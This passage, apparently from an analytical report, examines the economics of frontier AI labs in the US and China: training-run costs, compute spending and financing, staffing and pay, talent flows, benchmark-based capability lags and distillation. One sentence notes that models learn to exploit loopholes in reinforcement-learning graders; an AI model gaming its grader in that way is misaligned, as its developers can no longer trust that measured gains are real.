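The best-known confusion about these prices concerns DeepSeek-V3. In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek gave the training cost as $5.6 million. That figure covers 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The formula gives a similar answer. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP at six operations per parameter per token. At 35% utilisation, the run would take 2.6 million chip-hours and cost about $5.3 million.

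The figure was therefore plausible as the price of one run. But in January 2025 many investors and commentators mistook it for the cost of building a competitor to OpenAI, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. DeepSeek's report had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The closest American equivalent was the $40 million for GPT-4, or perhaps twice that at rental prices. OpenAI's yearly spending of billions covered much more than a final run.

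### The research behind a run

Denain and Wu tried to measure how much larger the research bill is. Epoch AI had already estimated OpenAI's spending for 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both companies publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could use the formula to estimate the cost of the companies' final runs.

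| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

For the two Chinese companies, the final training runs are those of models released in a period starting one quarter after the spending period, because a lab pays for compute months before it releases the model. The rest of the money went to experiments and other research.

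All three shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes research spending on video. Z.ai's research figure includes only what it paid for outside computing services, so its true share may be smaller. Denain and Wu give two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5–20% in their text and 1–10% in their appendix. The shares measure spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

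Followers should in theory need fewer experiments, because they can learn what works from publications, rumours and the leaders' own models. Three companies are too few to test this, and the evidence from them is mixed. MiniMax seems to fit, since its share is the highest and, according to Anthropic, it extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's without video. The saving is easier to see in the totals. OpenAI spent 23 times as much on research compute as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, though some of that difference paid for better models.

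In the example of the 10^26 FLOP run, the shares imply that a lab spending $160 million a year on final runs spends $700 million a year on all research compute if its share matches MiniMax's, or $1.7 billion if it matches OpenAI's.

### What the labs spend now

The American leaders now spend far more than that. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its cloud bill for 2025.

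These sums pay for inference as well as research. Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 expenses of three companies:

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, January–September | Z.ai, January–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
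| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | included above | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic figures are less reliable because they come from press reports of the company's projections, while the other two companies published theirs in listing documents. The MiniMax data also has a small mismatch, since its research compute here comes to $142 million for nine months, while Denain and Wu report almost the same amount, $141 million, for twelve.

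Compute was the largest expense at all three companies in the table. Staff used to account for a larger share of costs. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff, including their pay in shares, made up 29% to 49% of the development costs of GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models. Anthropic spent about $2 for every dollar of revenue, MiniMax about $6 and Z.ai almost $12.

### How the American labs pay

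Anthropic's finances have changed a great deal since then. They are now the best documented of any leading lab's because the company plans to list its shares on Nasdaq. On October 26 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American regulators require before such a listing, and it has since amended it.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Revenue therefore covered nearly all of its operating costs, including research. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that came from revaluing securities, mainly notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and revaluing them used no cash.

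Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). About half of that spending went to short-term capacity, which cost considerably more than it would have under a multi-year contract. A lab that orders too little compute in advance therefore has to pay more for it later.

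Ordering too much is also risky. By November 10, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives a figure of $417 billion, but describes it as leases.

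Some of these contracts oblige Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. In the amendment a week earlier, others worth $213.8 billion had termination rights or would start only under certain conditions. The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expected to pay under contracts without fixed amounts.

Anthropic can probably afford the next year's payments. At the end of October it reported run-rate revenue of $81 billion (recent sales extrapolated to a full year), though no outsider has checked the figure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, however, the commitments average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic would have to keep increasing its revenue, raise more money or cancel some of the contracts.

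How fast revenue will grow is uncertain. Anthropic's growth slowed after the spring, when revenue more than doubled in a quarter, but it did not stop. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, reports quarterly revenue of $4.8 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion in 2026, and argues that monthly sales barely rose between July and September. The later run-rate figure, which is a better guide, is about a quarter higher than the $65 billion that Anthropic had reportedly reached by the end of July, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*.

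Anthropic's suppliers help to finance its purchases. In April it agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, which invested $5 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $20 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Some of that investment will return to Amazon as payment for compute. Even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion, at least three quarters of the money for the contract will have to come from elsewhere.

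Lenders provide another part of the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's equipment and data centres. Investors created a separate company that can borrow $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and the supplier Broadcom will cover most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. Lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and are repaid last, so they get 8.5%.

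Five data-centre projects, with about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, borrowed another $15.2 billion in a similar way. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings for Anthropic's use, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. When Anthropic announced the building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, far too little to pay for it. Lenders accepted Anthropic's promise of future payments, together with the credit of Broadcom and Google.

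Epoch AI concludes that a lack of money is unlikely to limit the leaders' compute in the near future. That conclusion comes from one company during a period of record growth, and lenders could become less willing to lend. In October, Blodget pointed to rising interest rates and collapsing share prices among cloud companies that had borrowed tens of billions of dollars because they expected demand to grow fast.

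OpenAI depends more on investors. You and Bye put its run-rate revenue at a little over $40 billion in August, less than its planned spending on compute alone. Anthropic's revenue appears higher partly because the two companies have counted sales through cloud providers differently. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic records everything customers pay for Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and treats the providers' share as a cost. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of its sales through cloud providers.

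Google, Meta and SpaceX have other income, so they can keep funding a lab through a bad year or a weak model. But in June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The group as a whole would then have to borrow, sell shares or use its savings to keep building at the same rate.

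### How the Chinese labs pay

China's independent labs have less revenue and rely mainly on investors. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that as of August DeepSeek had raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in its first outside funding round and wanted to raise the same amount in a second. According to widely circulated notes of a conversation with investors, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, hoped to spend the money within six months. The article says Moonshot had raised about $7.5 billion since the start of the year.

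Z.ai and MiniMax have turned to the stock market for money. Z.ai had about 2.3 billion yuan ($320 million) in cash at the end of 2025, roughly what it had spent in the first half of that year. Its Hong Kong listing raised about 4 billion yuan ($560 million), and the company planned to raise another 15 billion ($2.1 billion) on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies. MiniMax was also seeking a second listing.

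The Chinese platform companies have far more to spend. Alibaba and Tencent together put about 120 billion yuan ($17 billion) of capital spending into AI in a single quarter, more than twice what DeepSeek had raised from outsiders. ByteDance is private and discloses less, but the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that it planned to invest about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026. Much of this money buys chips and buildings for cloud customers and other products, so none of these sums is a budget for training models. The spending also strains the companies. Alibaba announced an HK$80 billion ($10 billion) sale of new shares to pay for AI, its first such sale since it listed in Hong Kong.

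Revenue is the weakest part of the Chinese labs' finances. Epoch AI estimated in an October 2026 report by Wu and Ho that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The Chinese companies earn money from consumer apps, paid access to models, work for companies and governments, licence fees, and indirectly from cloud services and advertising.

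The independents get only a small part of that. Huxiu estimates the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot at just over $2 billion, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese figure relies partly on market rumours, but even if the three labs' actual revenue were five times the estimate, it would be only about a tenth of the American total. Alibaba earns about $7.3 billion a year from AI-related cloud products, including computing power that customers use to run other companies' models.

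Huxiu gives several reasons for the gap. American models are better, demand for AI is greater in the United States and customers there can pay more. Open weights also let other companies sell access to a Chinese model without sharing the revenue. American cloud companies such as CoreWeave compete to offer new Chinese models as soon as they come out, and the legal software company Harvey has built a product on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot has responded by writing its own licence for K3 to get more of the income from the model's use.

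Investors have so far accepted low revenue. In August they valued DeepSeek at $71 billion, Z.ai at about $67 billion and Moonshot at around $50 billion, together about 90 times the three labs' annualised revenue. That multiple is well above those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Huxiu. If revenue doesn't catch up, the labs will find it harder to raise their next round at a similar valuation, and they have no other business to fund them.

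### The price of entry

How much a new competitor would need depends on whether it wants to follow the leaders or match them.

A follower that spends $160 million a year on final runs could afford one run of 10^26 FLOP or several smaller ones. If final runs take the same share of its research compute as at MiniMax or Z.ai, it would need $700 million to $1.3 billion of research compute a year. Research compute made up 45% to 59% of all expenses at those two companies. At that share, the follower would spend between $1 billion and $3 billion a year in total.

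DeepSeek's fleet offers a rough check on this estimate. Its estimated 35,000 B300-equivalents have the throughput of nearly 90,000 H100s, which would cost about $1.5 billion a year to rent at $2 an hour each. MiniMax and Z.ai spent less in 2025, at annual rates of about $400 million and $600 million. But Liang reportedly wants to spend $7 billion in six months, which suggests that at least one follower expects the cost to rise well above $3 billion.

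A leader needs much more. Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute as of the third quarter, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. If about half goes to research, as at OpenAI in 2025, each spends $20 billion to $25 billion a year on research compute, or 15 to 35 times the follower's figure. Anthropic and OpenAI recover much of their total costs from customers, but a newcomer would have to find the research money before it had any customers. The cost is also rising, since Anthropic's commitments for the coming year are already more than 75% above its current rate of spending on compute.

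Only a few companies could pay that much from their own profits, and most of them already own a lab or a large stake in one. Independent labs behind the leaders cannot currently afford it. The $7.5 billion that Moonshot raised in 2026 would pay for about four months of a leading lab's research compute.

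## The researchers and engineers a lab needs

A large training run requires several kinds of expertise, and few people have practised any of them at full scale.

Infrastructure engineers keep the chips working together. After each batch of data, thousands of chips must exchange results before any can continue, so one broken chip can hold up all the others. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, about one every three hours. Each interruption meant finding the fault and restarting from a saved copy of the model.

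Pre-training researchers run the small experiments used to choose a model's design. Data engineers collect, filter and mix the training data. Post-training researchers write tasks and graders for reinforcement learning. If a grader has a loophole, the model learns to exploit it. Evaluation specialists check whether a change improved the model or only appeared to because test questions had leaked into its training data.

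Some of these jobs seem hard to fill. *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), by the job-advert tracking site FirstIn, found in August that OpenAI had been advertising for a data acquisition engineer for 2.9 years, and for a role in collective communication, the exchange of data between chips, for 2.3 years. But OpenAI may keep such adverts open permanently and have hired many people through them.

Engineers learn much of this work by doing it, and only a few labs can afford the largest training runs. The industry is also young. Pasricha reports in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic 300, apparently in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. Those totals include lawyers and sales staff.

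### Headcounts

| Lab | Staff | Date | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 5,300 | September 2026 | all employees |
| OpenAI | roughly 4,500 | July 2026 | all employees |
| Z.ai | 883 | June 2025 | all employees, about 74% of them in research and development |
| MiniMax | 385 | September 2025 | all employees, about 74% of them in research and development |
| DeepSeek | nearly 300 | April 2026 | research and engineering contributors to V4 |

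Anthropic's figure comes from its registration filing, according to *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (Ward, 2026). The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax come from their listing documents.

OpenAI's total is less certain. The Information's organisation chart listed more than 3,000 employees in November 2025 (Palazzolo and Muppidi, *OpenAI*) and roughly 4,500 in July 2026 (Palazzolo, *OpenAI*). But the Financial Times had already reported about 4,500 in March, so either OpenAI barely grew for four months or the July figure was old. Epoch AI warns that a newly reported headcount may be months old. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that market-research firms often give higher numbers than the press, and that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has cautioned against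 the higher numbers for his company.

The American labs' headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and much of the growth is commercial. OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, hiring in product development, engineering, research and sales (Republic World's *OpenAI Plans to Double Workforce to 8,000 by 2026*). Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the plan to a push to sell more to businesses. Google DeepMind's headcount is hard to compare with OpenAI's because, as Epoch AI's *AI companies* notes, many of the lab's support staff work elsewhere in Google.

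DeepSeek's figure counts authors, and ten of them had already left the company, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). LeoDex's *DeepSeek closes $7.4B funding round with employee non-poaching clause* puts the whole workforce at only about 150, which is hard to reconcile with the author list and may be out of date. Liu's *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI* (2026) reports that in June DeepSeek announced it would at least double the size of every department. It advertised 33 positions, one of which was open to people of any professional background.

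### What Chinese job adverts ask for

Chinese labs ask for much less experience than American ones. Wu and colleagues collected 1,604 job postings from the six Chinese companies in their study as of June 23, 2026. They compared the experience required for technical jobs there with that required at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, using 1,258 postings and taking the lowest number of years where an advert gave a range.

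The Chinese adverts asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience and the American ones for 5.5. Among adverts that stated a figure, the averages were 3.4 and 5.5. The study must have counted roughly half of the Chinese adverts as zero to get 1.6, but its notes are inconsistent about which ones. According to one note, it counted every advert without a stated requirement as zero, while according to another it counted only campus recruitment adverts as zero and excluded the others that stated no requirement.

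The first method overstates the gap if employers expect experience without giving a number. Using only stated figures probably understates it, because that leaves out adverts aimed at students. The real gap is probably between two and four years.

Campus recruitment accounts for nearly a fifth of the Chinese companies' open engineering roles. China's government urges universities to make it the main way graduates find work, and ByteDance runs a programme, Top Seed, for students and recent graduates. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company hires for ability rather than experience. In the United States, a company that openly preferred recent graduates could break employment law. Chinese labs may also ask for less experience because fewer people in China have it, though the adverts don't show whether this is a reason.

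The Chinese labs' jobs are also less concentrated in one place than the American labs' jobs. Beijing appears in 63% of the Chinese postings that give a location, and 93% name at least one of Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. Wu and colleagues suggest that China has several centres because provinces subsidise local companies and because strong universities are in different cities. About 85% of the American labs' postings are in San Francisco. An engineer there can change employers without moving house, and California law makes most non-compete agreements unenforceable, so know-how spreads easily between labs.

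Job adverts also give clues about a lab's plans. DeepSeek and Moonshot recruit mainly for language models and products built on them, whereas ByteDance and Alibaba also recruit for robotics and wearable devices. MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all advertised jobs connected with building or running their own data centres. In one advert, ByteDance says it prefers applicants who have worked with Huawei's Ascend chips or with chips from Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker. Adapting software to several kinds of chip is extra work that a lab with enough Nvidia hardware can avoid.

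But the adverts don't show how many chips a lab has or whom it eventually hires, and Wu and colleagues found nothing in them about renting computing power abroad. DeepSeek had only 47 postings, about 3% of the total, so the combined results reveal little about DeepSeek. Labs also recruit many of their most valuable people directly.

### Pay and poaching

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few people in leadership roles had received offers that large, and that the offers weren't simply signing bonuses.

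The campaign did not quickly make Meta a leader. In 2026 Gul still left it out of his three top contenders, although a year is a short time to assemble a team and train a new series of models. Meta has also lost people, including a prominent researcher from Meta Superintelligence Labs whom OpenAI had hired by June 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*).

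Ordinary employees at the leading American labs are expensive too. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) puts the cost at more than $100,000 per person per month. The filing supports this, with personnel expenses of $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026. That is about $99,000 a month for each of the 5,300 people Anthropic had in September, but it had fewer people earlier in the year, so the actual average was higher. Much of the cost is pay in shares, which accounted for nearly three quarters of the increase in personnel expenses over the first half of 2025.

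OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on staff in 2025, mostly on salaries and share awards. It employed an average of 110 people that year, so it spent about £2.3 million ($3 million) on each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Senior researchers may make up an unusually large share of such a small office, so the average may not apply to the whole company.

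Average pay is far lower at the Chinese independents. Epoch AI records staff costs of $72 million at Z.ai for the first half of 2025 and $48 million at MiniMax for the first nine months. Given the headcounts above, both companies spent about $165,000 per person per year, roughly a seventh of Anthropic's figure. The figures cover different years, and Anthropic's shares have risen a great deal in value, but these factors are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

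The best-known Chinese researchers earn much more than that. ByteDance hired Guo Daya from DeepSeek in 2026 for a package that could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*, attributes the figure to the Chinese business outlet LatePost, which cited unnamed sources.

DeepSeek has lost at least five important researchers since the middle of 2025. According to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*, they had worked on base models, reasoning, and models that handle images, and went to four other Chinese companies: Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai. LeoDex, a weak source, reports that DeepSeek made its new investors promise not to recruit its staff, and that it wanted the funding round mainly to give employees shares and options.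 Tencent was among the investors, so DeepSeek had a reason to ask for such a promise.

### Movement between China and the United States

Many AI researchers in the United States come from China. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that, of the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Those institutions include universities, so the shares at the frontier labs could differ.

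Most established Chinese researchers at American institutions have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that higher salaries, talented colleagues and access to much more compute attract them.

In April 2025, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, traced the careers of the 223 researchers behind DeepSeek's first five major papers. Their June 2026 update added the papers on V3.2 and V4, bringing the total to 356 researchers. They found institutional affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, down from 55.2% a year earlier.

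Only 31 people contributed to all seven papers, and ten of them had no recorded work or study outside China. DeepSeek therefore didn't depend on American training for most of its researchers, though it benefited from that training. The 80 researchers with some American affiliation had the most citations on average, and most of them are now in China.

Of the contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them also returned to China. But these figures don't measure how often Chinese researchers go home, because a study of DeepSeek's contributors will naturally include many who did. The Carnegie study has the opposite bias, since it began with people who already had positions in the United States. The two results are compatible, because the United States has kept most of its established Chinese researchers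 while China has trained or regained enough people to staff a strong lab.

The Chinese government is trying to keep AI specialists in the country. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that since early 2026 it has restricted foreign travel by leading specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. China already restricted travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies, according to the Korean news site iNews24. By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission for even short trips abroad, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report. Officials had become more worried about losing talent after Meta bought the Chinese-founded start-up Manus for $2 billion, a deal that China later ordered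 it to undo.

General rules that took effect in September also let the authorities stop people from leaving China if they consider them a danger to industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). These measures make it harder for American labs to recruit senior people from China. They could also encourage ambitious researchers to leave early in their careers, before the restrictions apply to them, and discourage those already abroad from returning.

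### Whether people or chips are the real limit

Some people in the industry argue that talent limits a lab more than chips do. Labs spend more on compute than on staff, but talent could still be harder to get.

High pay is evidence that good researchers are scarce, but it also reflects how much compute they have to work with. A leading American lab spends at least $20 billion a year on research compute, as estimated above. A researcher who gets the same results with 1% less compute saves the lab at least $200 million a year. On MiniMax's research bill, the same discovery would save $1.4 million. An American lab can therefore afford to pay far more for the same person, and a researcher who wants to test ideas at large scale has a second reason to go there.

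DeepSeek has shown that a lab can train a strong model with a few hundred researchers and engineers, but they may be exceptionally good, so its example doesn't show that talent is unimportant. The success of Meituan, a food-delivery company, is better evidence that the necessary skills have spread in China. Wu and colleagues observe that it is more common there for companies outside the AI industry to build fairly good language models from scratch. If Meituan can assemble a capable team, a shortage of skilled people is probably not the main obstacle to training a near-frontier model in China, where chips are harder to obtain.

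Meta had far more compute than any independent Chinese lab, but it still had to spend heavily on recruitment when its models fell behind. For a company that can already buy enough chips, a team that knows how to use them may be harder to find.

AI agents could change this balance by doing some of the engineers' work. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A lab with plenty of compute can make up for a shortage of engineers by running agents, but a lab short of chips would have to take the compute for them from its experiments or its customers.

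## How to check a lab's models

Chips, money and staff give a lab the chance to train a good model, but the best evidence that it can do so is a model that outsiders have tested. Tests can show how far the model is behind the best ones, though they reveal much less about how much of its ability comes from other labs' models rather than the lab's own work.

### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because an easy one stops distinguishing between models once they all score near 100%, and a very hard one can't distinguish between weaker ones. Evaluators therefore combine many benchmarks into an index.

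CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this for DeepSeek's V4-Pro with a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. Because the method accounts for task difficulty, it can compare models that took partly different tests.

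CAISI reports models' ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4-Pro's odds. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a similar idea. To turn its scores into a capability lag, we can find the first leading model that scored at least as high as the follower's model and count the time between the two releases. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026 and scored 151.6. In Epoch AI's table, the first closed model (one with private weights) to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, so the lag is five months.

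By the same calculation, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was eight months behind. It came out two weeks before K2.6 and scored 149.9, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025. A difference of 1.7 points changed the lag by three months, because the leaders' best score rises in jumps and barely moved between August and November.

The scores are uncertain too. K2.6's interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end, K2.6 would have been more than eight months behind, and at the high end it would have been ahead of every model in the table at the time. The other models' intervals have a similar shape, so the scores probably share much of the error, and the models' order is more certain than the intervals suggest.

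Averages are steadier, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag of the best open-weight models between January and May 2026 at four months, or eight index points. A similar number of points separates GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same gap in ability can therefore correspond to four months or more than eight, depending on how fast the leaders were improving.

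### Company benchmarks, arenas and independent tests

DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's individual results show where the difference comes from:

| Test | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
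| PUMaC 2024 (public mathematics competition) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (programming, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4-Pro scored about as well as the other two models on the public science and mathematics tests, where all three were close to the maximum. It scored much lower than them on the two tests whose tasks aren't public. Questions from public tests can leak into training data, and a lab can choose which results to publish. CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the gap.

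CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, and it wrote PortBench itself, so its results could be biased. But the ARC puzzles, which come from an independent foundation, show a similar gap.

Public voting arenas avoid the problem of leaked answers. A user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and the arena turns the votes into a ranking. But voters often can't check whether a long answer is correct, so they may reward a pleasant style. A lab can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025 Meta reached second place on the best-known arena with a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and wasn't the one it released.

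Independent firms run their own tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the ten evaluations behind the firm's Intelligence Index, including tests of office work, programming, science and factual knowledge. The firm changes the tests as models improve, so scores from different months may not be comparable. The same model, Kimi K3, scored 57 in July 2026 and 44 in October.

A lab's own figures aren't always flattering. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and ranked it just behind Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis measured 67% and ranked it first, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Moonshot also published a scientific computing result in which its model trailed Opus 5.5 by 25 points.

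### The lag in late 2026

Much of the recent evidence concerns hacking and cyber defence, which governments test closely. Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* on December 8, 2026. Dan Wang gave a broader judgement in Freedom Frequency.

| Source | Date (2026) | Comparison | Lag in months |
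|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May | best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4-Pro and American models, general ability | about 8 |
| UK AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | October | best open-weight and closed models, cyber | 6–7 |
| Freedom Frequency | November | Chinese and American labs, Wang's judgement | 6–9 |
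| UK AISI | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5, cyber | 4–5, from their release dates |

Some estimates fall outside this range. Chow wrote in July that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks (*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, 2026). EconoTimes reports a lag of 93 days on another index (*Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Ahmed suggests that Chinese models may be up to nine months behind (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, 2026).

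Part of the spread comes from the type of task. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old Claude model on 70 short exercises, each testing a particular hacking skill. In a simulated attack on a company network, which takes a human expert about 20 hours, it matched only a seven-month-old Claude model. A model that does well on short tasks may still do badly on long ones. UK AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models.

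A measured lag also describes only the past. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever recorded. In July nobody could know how soon an open-weight model would match them. By December K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks, and UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". It added that Mythos 5 isn't Anthropic's most capable model.

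These figures leave out models that American labs are using only internally. If a leader had used its best model for three months before releasing it, a public lag of six months would mean that the follower's released model was nine months behind the leader's internal one. Chinese labs hold back unfinished models too, so the gap between the two sides' internal models would be less than nine months. It would still exceed six if American labs hold their models back for longer than Chinese labs do, which is likely when they restrict a model for safety reasons.

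Measures of open-weight models also leave out Chinese models with private weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max Preview. In April this made no difference, because Qwen scored slightly lower than the open-weight K2.6 on Epoch AI's index.

### How distillation helps a follower

A lab distils a stronger model, known as the teacher, by sending it tasks and training its own model on the answers. Labs do this openly with their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones. The dispute is over Chinese labs using American competitors' models as teachers without permission.

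Distillation saves the most money where the leading lab had to find solutions by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model learns mainly from attempts that succeed. If it solves a hard programming task once in a thousand attempts, the lab pays for about a thousand attempts for each success. A teacher model that solves the task reliably can supply a worked solution on the first attempt. Its answers also reflect the data, graders and training methods that the leader chose after many failed experiments, which the follower doesn't have to repeat.

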